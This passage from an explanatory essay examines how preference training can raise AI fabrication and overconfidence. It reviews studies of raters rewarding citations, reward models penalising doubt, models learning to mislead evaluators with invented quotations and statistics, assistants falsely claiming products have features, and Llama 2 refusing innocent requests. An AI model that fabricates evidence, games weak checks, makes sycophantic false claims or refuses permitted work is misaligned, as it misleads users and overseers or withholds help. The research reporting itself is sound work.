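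Citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations did not increase trust more than one. Participants could hover over a link to see its address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they inspected a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants chose which links to inspect, so they may have already doubted those answers. Even so, the result is consistent with irrelevant citations increasing trust only when readers don't inspect them.

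*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied choices between answers, which are closer to the comparisons used in preference training. Visitors to a public website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. They cast about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025, and answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim attached to it and classified the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. In the statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so both were associated with nearly the same advantage. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

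Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may have been better in other ways, and voters also liked longer answers. The links in both studies led to real web pages, so neither study tested how voters respond to invented court cases or articles. But voters mostly seem to have rewarded the presence of a source without checking what it said, and by the same habit they would reward a well-formatted fake.

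Raters can also mark down answers that express doubt, the alternative to fabrication. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of compared answers, one of them synthetic, for phrases of certainty and uncertainty. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of the losing texts and 4.47% of the winning ones. Phrases that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common among the losers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to both kinds of phrase.

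However, fabrications such as invented citations usually get most of the benefit of these phrases just by being written as plain statements. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time if it began with an expression of certainty, and almost as often if it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up.

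### From human judges to a reward model

These judges were all people, but models can also act as judges, and their biases need separate evidence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a test for authority bias in model judges, following a method by Chen and colleagues. The tester adds a book citation, a website reference or a quotation from a famous person to an answer and checks whether this changes the judge's verdict. The test isolates the effect of citing an authority better than the Search Arena votes do, because the tester decides where the references go. But we couldn't infer from a model judge's result how a person would have voted.

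A reward model is a model judge trained to imitate human choices. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it gives a score $r_w$ to the answer the rater preferred and $r_l$ to the one that lost. Training reduces the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater would choose the winner. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner is ahead by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. A contractor who ranked nine of InstructGPT's answers produced 36 such pairs. OpenAI encouraged ties when answers seemed equally good, but dropped them from the training data.

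Suppose one kind of answer beats another in a share $p$ of comparisons. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$, which happens when the difference between the scores is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula used to train the reward model accounts only for which response raters chose, not why. If raters choose a response with a fake citation because they haven't checked it, the reward model learns to score fake citations higher, just as it would if they had checked the citation and found it real.

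A reward model could in principle do better than its raters by using what it learned in pretraining to recognise that a case doesn't exist. InstructGPT's reward model was probably too small to do this well. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI used it to train assistants with up to 175 billion, because larger reward models needed more compute and were less stable in training. It had probably stored fewer real titles than the largest assistant it scored, just as the smaller Galactica models had stored fewer than the larger ones.

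The reward model also imitated the raters imperfectly. In a test, a reward model of this kind predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for contractors who had contributed to its training data and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose choices it had not seen. Some of the errors are random disagreement, but a systematic error can teach the assistant to give answers that the reward model overrates.

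### How reward models score doubt

One such error concerns expressions of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four collections of comparisons described above. They had it score only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", to a question about a country's capital. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt averaged −1.86.

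The reward model scored plain openings 5.89 points higher than doubtful ones. By the formula for $\sigma$, that gap predicts that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The preferences in the training data were much weaker, so the reward model may have turned a slight human dislike of hedging into a severe penalty. But reward models don't usually score replies without an answer, so the penalty may be quite different in ordinary conversations.

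In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer to each prompt is marked as better. They added a line stating the answerer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested a reward model called ArmoRM and also Tulu 2, an assistant tuned with Direct Preference Optimization, which lets the assistant serve as a reward model.

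| Choice | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer over better answer, no confidence stated | 8% | 25% |
| Better answer with high confidence over the same answer with low confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over the same answer with low confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over better answer with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

Both models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, even when those answers were the worse ones. A good scorer would favor low confidence on worse answers. The stated confidence numbers were enough to make ArmoRM score the worse answer higher most of the time, which it almost never did without them. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2.

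These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones. Leng and colleagues compared high with low confidence, and their prompt asked for a number. In both studies, the models gave their lowest scores to answers that expressed doubt.

Assistants seem to learn the same preference. Leng and colleagues asked versions of two assistants from before and after preference training to rate their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. The earlier versions gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned ones gave mostly high ratings. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in how OpenAI's models expressed confidence in words. The base model and the imitation-stage model expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version tuned on human preferences expressed certainty more often.

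The bias also affects newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader of a widely used ranking and the older OpenAssistant model. They made answers uncertain by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning. Uncertainty should make a wrong answer less bad, but all five models preferred wrong answers without the added phrase. When only the correct answer was uncertain, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Four of the models are newer than the assistants of 2022 to 2024, so the results show that the bias has lasted, but not how large it was when ChatGPT came out.

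The penalty for hedging can be reduced, though. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedged wording, and removed it. Afterwards, the models preferred direct wording on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and uncertain wording where they had not. So the models had some information about which answers were doubtful, but the penalty had kept it from affecting their preferences. Leng and colleagues instead trained a reward model to prefer high confidence only on the better answers. On school mathematics problems, an assistant trained with this reward model stated its confidence more accurately than one trained in the usual way, and got slightly more answers right.

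All these tests added doubt to an answer that still gave the user something specific. They don't measure how a reward model would score "I know of no such case", which contains no hedged claim. That reply seems likely to score badly if raters find it unhelpful, but InstructGPT's reward for humility shows that different instructions to raters could change the result.

### The optimisation

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the basic objective of the reinforcement learning stage is to make the average of the following as large as possible:

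$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives this answer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, from the imitation stage, gives it. The second term is the drift penalty. If training makes an answer ten times more likely, the penalty for giving it is $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the assistant close to the starting model, and a small one lets training change it more to raise its scores. OpenAI trained its main version of InstructGPT with an additional term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text, which made its results on standard tests fall less.

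Without that extra term, there is a simple formula for the best possible assistant:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If there are two kinds of answer, and all answers of the same kind get the same score, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between the two scores.

The starting model matters because training multiplies its probabilities rather than replacing them. If it almost never produces answers that admit ignorance, scoring them well may have little effect, since the reward model rarely gets one to score. Demonstrations that always supply a specific answer could therefore make fabrication harder to remove later.

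The reward model's score only approximates what developers want. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on preference training, explains that training an assistant to raise this score improves it at first but can eventually make it worse. In one experiment he describes, researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the assistant's gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

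A stronger drift penalty reduces this problem, and comparing two reward models, each trained on half the data, can help detect it. But that comparison only finds errors that differ between the halves. If raters missed fake references in both, both reward models would learn to score them highly, and the assistant would appear to improve on both.

The same training can also teach an assistant to decline requests. In 2023, users complained that Llama 2 Chat refused innocent questions, such as Lambert's example of how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines and data determine the balance between safety and usefulness. It was probably easier to teach models to refuse dangerous requests than to admit ignorance, because a rater can see from the wording that a request looks dangerous but can't see which facts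 the model is missing.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the steps fit together. A user asks for a court case that supports an argument, and no such case exists. The assistant can either cite a fake case or reply "I found none". Suppose raters prefer the fake case in 80% of the comparisons they don't check and in 5% of those they do. If they check 10% of the comparisons, the fake case wins

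$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.725$$

or 72.5% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of

$$\log \frac{0.725}{0.275} \approx 0.97$$

in favour of the fake. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and that $\beta = 0.5$. Training multiplies the odds of fabricating by $e^{0.97/0.5} \approx 6.95$. The optimised assistant therefore fabricates $6.95 / 7.95$ of the time, or about 87%, although it began at 50% and the raters caught nearly every fake they checked.

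| Comparisons checked | Fake case wins | Reward gap | Assistant fabricates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 87% |
| 25% | 61% | 0.46 | 71% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 35% | −0.62 | 22% |
| 100% | 5% | −2.94 | 0.3% |

If raters check a share $c$ of the comparisons, the fake wins $0.80 - 0.75c$ of the time. When $c$ is above 40%, the fake wins less than half the time and training discourages fabrication. The 40% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If raters preferred an unchecked fake only 60% of the time, they would need to check just over 18% of comparisons. Better instructions about honest answers could therefore reduce the amount of checking needed.

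The 10% in the example is close to the rate in Ding and colleagues' study, where participants looked at a link for 9.8% of answers with citations. But those participants were ordinary users, and hovering over a link is much easier than looking up a court case. Nobody has published the corresponding rate for the raters behind ChatGPT or Bard.

The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because the final percentage also depends on the other assumptions. If the starting model fabricated only 10% of the time, the same reward gap would raise this to 44%. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, the formula makes fabrication almost certain for any gap near 0.97, but a real training run has a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the formula's optimum.

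The example is also generous to the reward model, because it assumes that the model scores fake cases separately from real ones. If it can't tell them apart, it will give both about the same score. Suppose raters check every comparison, and 80% of the cases cited in the training data are real. Raters prefer a real case to "I found none" 95% of the time and a fake one 5% of the time. Answers that cite a case then win

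$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

or 77% of the time, so the reward model gives a high score to any answer with a case in it. When no real case exists, an assistant optimised with the same $\beta$ and even starting odds would invent one about 92% of the time, even though the raters had checked everything.

Fabrications are easier to catch in closed-domain tasks, because the prompt includes the source text and both the rater and the reward model can check the answer against it. This may help explain why InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on such tasks. When a chat model cites a case from memory, the reward model can check the citation only against what it has retained from training about real cases.

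## Accuracy measured before and after preference training

Several research groups have compared the same model, or closely related models, before and after preference training. None of them counted invented references or court cases, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often models invent them.

### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence that human ratings reduce fabrication is InstructGPT's fabrication rate on closed-domain tasks, which was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate human-written answers, so the ratings may not have caused the improvement.

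Ouyang and colleagues showed the fabrication rate for an imitation-only model in a bar chart, and some readers concluded from it that preference training had made fabrication worse. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT in January 2022, gives the numbers, which support that conclusion.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
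| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The model trained only to imitate demonstrations fabricated less than a fifth as often as GPT-3, but InstructGPT fabricated more than twice as often as that model. So the improvement over GPT-3 seems to come from the demonstrations, and training on ratings seems to have undone part of it.

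The figures combine models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), so they don't show what happened in the largest one. The announcement's 17.2% also differs from the paper's 21%, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The three models being compared rank in the same order with either number.

The imitation-only model also wasn't exactly the model that OpenAI went on to train with ratings. It had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, while the reinforcement learning run started from a version that had gone through them only twice, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. That version may already have fabricated more than 7.8% of the time, in which case the ratings did less damage than the table suggests.

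Contractors nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest imitation-only model 73.4% of the time, which shows that a model can please its raters more while making up more on one kind of task. The result isn't strong evidence that the contractors liked fabrication, because closed-domain tasks were a small share of the prompts and InstructGPT could easily have won on the others.

By contrast, preference training doubled the score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The imitation stage had made no real difference to the score. The two results are compatible because many people have written down the misconceptions, whereas a fabricated detail may never have been written before. Raters probably also find it easier to recognise a well-known myth than an invented page number.

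Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. They report that the preference-trained models tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and that GPT-3 was worse at this. The detailed scores for the 175-billion-parameter models don't fit this pattern as neatly. In the table, an uninformative answer is true but doesn't answer the question. Both prompts included worked examples.

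| Model | False, ordinary prompt | Uninformative, ordinary prompt | False, told to abstain | Uninformative, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 56.2% | 19.6% |
| Imitation only | 48.5% | 24.4% | 14.8% | 64.6% |
| Preference training without pretraining text | 24.5% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 39.0% | 29.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the imitation-only model gave uninformative answers about a quarter of the time, and preference training almost eliminated them. This mostly helped on this test, because most of the answers that replaced them were true. When told to abstain, InstructGPT gave many more uninformative answers, but it also gave more false ones than before. The variant trained without the extra pretraining text followed the instruction much better.

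These scores have limited reliability because other language models graded the answers. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic grades overstated the preference-trained models' gains. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small. The scores do show that the model could still abstain after preference training, at least when explicitly prompted to.

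### Biographies by Llama 2

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of harm to accuracy when models answer from memory. The researchers put the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model through both tuning stages and counted its true and false statements after each one.

For the imitation stage, the researchers used 3,200 instructions from the volunteer-written OpenAssistant collection, each paired with the best human answer. For preference training, the imitation-stage model wrote several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and, in place of human raters, scored each answer for how well it followed the instruction. The researchers then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones for Direct Preference Optimization.

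They tested each version by asking it for biographies of 183 people. An automatic tool called FActScore split each biography into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia.

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After the imitation stage | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 |
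| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 |

False facts roughly doubled in the imitation stage and rose by nearly a third in preference training. The first comparison is weaker because the five examples showed the base model how long and detailed a biography should be, while the tuned models had no such guide. The second is much cleaner because it uses the same prompt and the same model before and after preference training.

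Preference training made the model's biographies longer, adding an average of 3.5 true facts and 8.2 false ones to each. About 70% of the net addition was false, compared with 56% of the facts in biographies written before preference training.

Length explains much of this. The biographies became 22% longer and the number of false facts rose by 31%, so a given amount of text contained only slightly more false facts. However, a reader who copies a whole biography would copy about eight more of them.

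Lin and colleagues ran two other tests, which are more favourable to preference training. One used 241 factual questions from a general set of instructions (Alpaca Fact), and the other used 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources (FAVA).

| Test | Before preference training (true / false) | After (true / false) | Llama 2 Chat (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 22.3 / 36.4 |
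| FAVA | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 28.0 / 31.3 |

On Alpaca Fact, average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of false facts also rose. On FAVA, the model added almost seven true facts and only one false one, even though its answers were 69% longer. Average accuracy on FAVA still fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.9%, because the average weights short and long answers equally.

So preference training made this model say more, and the effect on accuracy depended on how much more it knew about the subject. Lin and colleagues give two examples that fit this. Every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography of the actor Ji Sung. For the much more obscure actress Marianne McAndrew, the imitation-stage model wrote a fairly short biography, while the preference-trained model wrote a detailed one with many errors. The citation audits also found more errors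 on obscure topics.

This experiment provides limited evidence about human approval because the self-scoring step used a language model as the judge, and model judges may rate long answers higher than people do. Llama 2 Chat provides some more direct evidence. Meta trained it on a large number of human comparisons, and its biographies contained the most false facts of any version. But Meta also used different written demonstrations and extensive safety training, so the difference between Llama 2 Chat and the other versions can't be attributed to human ratings alone.

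It is also hard to tell how much of this is fabrication in the narrow sense, because FActScore counts both an invented film role and a real role given to the wrong actor as false. It also didn't cover references.

### GPT-4's confidence

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compares the base model's confidence with the finished model's, though this comparison doesn't measure how often either one invents facts. The researchers gave both versions questions from a multiple-choice exam and compared the probability each version gave to its answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 for the finished one.

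The model was no less knowledgeable after preference training. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, it averaged 73.7% before the training and 74.0% after.

A possible reason is that preference training multiplies the odds a model assigns to an answer, which can make it more confident without changing its answer. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and the first is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores the first answer slightly higher and training multiplies its odds by 2.7, its probability rises to 80%. The model still gives the same answer and is right 60% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 20 points. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

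Losing calibration is not necessarily bad, since a model could also lose it by learning to abstain more. GPT-4 seems to have lost it mostly by becoming too sure of its answers, which does nothing to prevent fabrication. But a model can't abstain or invent a source on a multiple-choice exam, so the measurement can't show whether GPT-4 became more likely to do either. It also can't separate the effects of the demonstrations, human comparisons and special training against fabrication that OpenAI used in tuning.

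### Wrong answers that look right

Preference training could also make errors harder to notice without changing how many there are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning.

The first task was reading comprehension. A model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 already trained to imitate human answers and arguments, then trained it further in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question. The other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers.

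The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The rule's results correlated with people's judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

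The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They didn't know which version of a model had written an answer. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers to questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Change in approval of all answers |
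|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the first and third increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong answers on both tasks, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading run, the evaluators' judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

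Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. More than 70% of evaluators made more errors after each of the three training runs.

Some of the approved answers relied on fabricated evidence. The reading models made up evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but evaluators found it more convincing afterwards. Earlier, it had sometimes been nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. In one example, the model argued that open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds. It gave what looked like quotations, with precise figures for the economic benefit to Britain and Australia and the names of the researchers who had supposedly calculated them. An evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because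 of the "statement and statistics".

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the fake cases in Mata, since the model was supporting a claim with specific sources. Wen and colleagues show that training made the fabricated evidence more persuasive, but they didn't count how often the model fabricated evidence before and after training.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary chatbots. The evaluators could not read the whole passage in three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. But real raters sometimes worked under similar time limits, and they often had no source text. The programming result is harder to use as evidence about approval, because a model trained to pass two easy tests learns from an automatic check rather than from human judgment. A check that covers only simple cases can teach a model to write convincing wrong answers as effectively as a hurried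 person can.

### Claims about unknown products

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, in an artificial shopping task. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech made without regard for whether it is true. The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before and after preference training. The trained versions came from the group's earlier work, which had rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

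In the task, an assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. The assistant has a table of the products' features, while the shopper sees only the prices and asks about a particular feature. In the table, the researchers listed the cheapest product as having that feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the entry out. They then used another language model to classify what the assistant told the shopper. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

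| What the table showed | Assistant said the product had the feature, before | After | Assistant was uncertain, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row is the most relevant to fabrication. Before preference training, the assistant usually admitted when it had no information. Afterwards, it hardly ever did, and instead told the shopper that the product had the feature. This resembles closed-domain fabrication because the assistant could have learned from the table that the information was missing.

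In the bottom row, the assistant usually said that the product had the feature, even though it had been told that the product lacked it. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain these false answers, which are closer to sycophancy or a salesman's lie.

Liang and colleagues also tried to measure indifference to truth directly. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the product and took the probability of its answer as its belief $p$. They recorded what it told the shopper as $y$, with 1 for a claim that the statement was true and 0 for a claim that it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

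$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. If a model says that a statement is true only when it gives it a high probability, the correlation is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it says the same thing whatever probability it gives, the correlation is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of its measured belief would have a correlation of −1 and so also an index of 0, because a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. Preference training raised the index by 0.285. How well such a probability captures a model's belief is a separate problem.

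A third measure used OpenAI's o3-mini model to look for four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims (confident statements without evidence). Unverified claims rose by 55.6% on the shopping task, 9.4% on a set of 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 roles, and 4.2% on political questions. All three figures appear to be percentage points.

Unverified claims are a rough proxy for fabrication. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant says without support that a drone delivery system significantly reduces delivery time, which could well be true. People also found such labels hard to apply, and the human participants agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. The model judge agreed with the majority of them 70% to 90% of the time.

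The shopping results probably exaggerate what happened to ordinary assistants. The reward was immediate satisfaction, and a shopper who can't see the features can't catch a false claim. This corresponds to the rater who checks nothing in the worked example about invented court cases. The increases outside the shopping task were much smaller, but in the same direction. The experiment is most useful for showing what rewarding approval can do when nobody checks the claims.

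### Rewarding truth instead of approval

Someone who thinks preference training is basically sound could accept all of these results and reply that the researchers rewarded the wrong thing. On this view, training produces long answers and cheerful claims when raters or reward models score them highly, and the same method should reduce fabrication if accurate answers score highly instead. Schulman similarly suggested in his Berkeley talk that the reward should penalize fabrication more heavily.

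Wen and colleagues found some evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors persuasive. They also trained models with a reward for being correct, using the full set of tests or the known answer. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

Preference pairs can also target accuracy directly. As Lin and colleagues describe it, Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to the same question and used a fact-checking score to choose which to prefer. Lin and colleagues tried this method on biographies with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. True facts per biography rose from 13.4 in an imitation-stage version to 15.4, and false ones fell from 21.8 to 20.7. The improvement was small, but the 70-billion-parameter model got worse, gaining eight false facts when it was trained to follow instructions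 better.

For the larger model, Lin and colleagues built a fuller method, FLAME, that changes both stages. They first had the model sort instructions into those that need a factual answer and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In the imitation stage, they replaced the human answers to factual instructions with answers from the base model, so that the demonstrations wouldn't contain facts the model had never learned. In preference training, they kept the ordinary instruction-following pairs and added 3,315 pairs in which the preferred answer had the largest share of facts that a search-based checker could confirm.

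A version of GPT-4 measured helpfulness by comparing answers to 805 general instructions. The win rates below are against the model with ordinary preference training, so that model's own rate is 50% by definition.

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation stage only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Plus ordinary preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
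| Plus preference training for accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Plus both kinds of pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Both kinds of pairs and the changed imitation stage | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training for accuracy alone reduced false facts, but it left the model less helpful than ordinary preference training would have. Lin and colleagues describe this as a loss of instruction-following ability. It is a loss relative to ordinary preference training, but the model still did much better than it had before any preference training.

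Combining the two kinds of pairs largely avoided that drawback. The full method produced 19% fewer false facts than ordinary training, slightly more true ones, and about the same win rate. It also reduced false facts on the other two tests.

When the researchers skipped the sorting step and applied the accuracy pairs to every kind of instruction, false facts fell further, from 30.3 to 25.3, but the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%. Improving accuracy therefore reduced helpfulness, and sorting mainly avoided that loss on instructions where accuracy wasn't needed.

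These results support the reply, but rewarding accuracy only reduced the damage. Even the full method left 28.5 false facts in the average biography, more than the ordinary imitation-stage model produced and about twice as many as the base model with its five examples.

Preference training that favors true answers can even make a model less accurate. In another biography experiment with the smaller model, Lin and colleagues gave the base model access to a search tool, which raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then built preference pairs that always favored the search-assisted biography over the base model's unaided one. A rater who cared only about accuracy would usually have made the same choices. After training on these pairs, the model's accuracy without the search tool fell to 23.5%. It produced 34.9 false facts per biography, compared with 23.7 for an imitation-stage version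 that had learned from search-assisted biographies.

Lin and colleagues think this happened because the winning biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. It could learn from a few hundred examples that detailed, specific biographies win, but not the thousands of details it was missing. Expert demonstrations are risky for the same reason, and choosing the truer of two answers doesn't fix the problem.

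The problem was probably milder for InstructGPT, because its contractors compared answers from OpenAI's own models, which had no search tool and were trained on similar text. It would be more serious for a developer who compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model or a human expert. In the successful experiments, both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, so the preferred answer was more likely to contain only facts the model might have learned.

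## What the model represents when it invents a source

Developers can teach an assistant to admit ignorance only if something in the model differs between a source it has learned and one it is making up. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests that such a difference exists, since the copy trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also abstained on new ones. References could be harder than trivia, because a fake title consists of the same familiar phrases as a real one. Whether the difference exists for references also affects whether fabrication counts as dishonesty, since a model with no information that a source is fake may be unreliable but is hard to call dishonest.

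### Asking for the authors

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for this information only by asking the models questions. They picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing references per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each person's verdicts matched the Bing results for at least 99.

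GPT-4 fabricated 47% of the reference titles it generated, ChatGPT 60%, and a tuned version of GPT-3 74%. The three sizes of Llama 2 Chat fabricated between 66% and 77%.

The researchers then asked each model direct and indirect questions about its own titles. They asked directly whether the reference exists, using three wordings and sampling ten answers to each, and took the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect test, they asked who wrote it in three separate conversations and had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect method comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories.

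The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random real title scores higher than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1. For GPT-4, the author question reached 0.878 and the plainest direct question 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 Chat, the author question worked better than any direct one. None of the questions worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

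Some invented titles passed because the model named the same likely author every time. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, in all three conversations. Some real titles failed because the model had learned the title but not the authors.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references, and that the fault may lie more in how it generates text than in its training. The first conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4 if "know" means only that the model's answers contain information about whether a reference is invented. But the researchers questioned the model after it had written the title, so the experiment doesn't show that this information was available when it began writing. *How LLMs Cite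 and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of ten models, also found that keeping only references that recur when the prompt is repeated reduces fabrication.

### The familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The release date suggests that the model was trained on human preferences.

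A neuron in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million simpler units called features, and labelled each feature by reading the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They then tested the diagram by turning features up or down in the original model.

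Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. This is how a base model behaves, since such a sentence normally goes on to name a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

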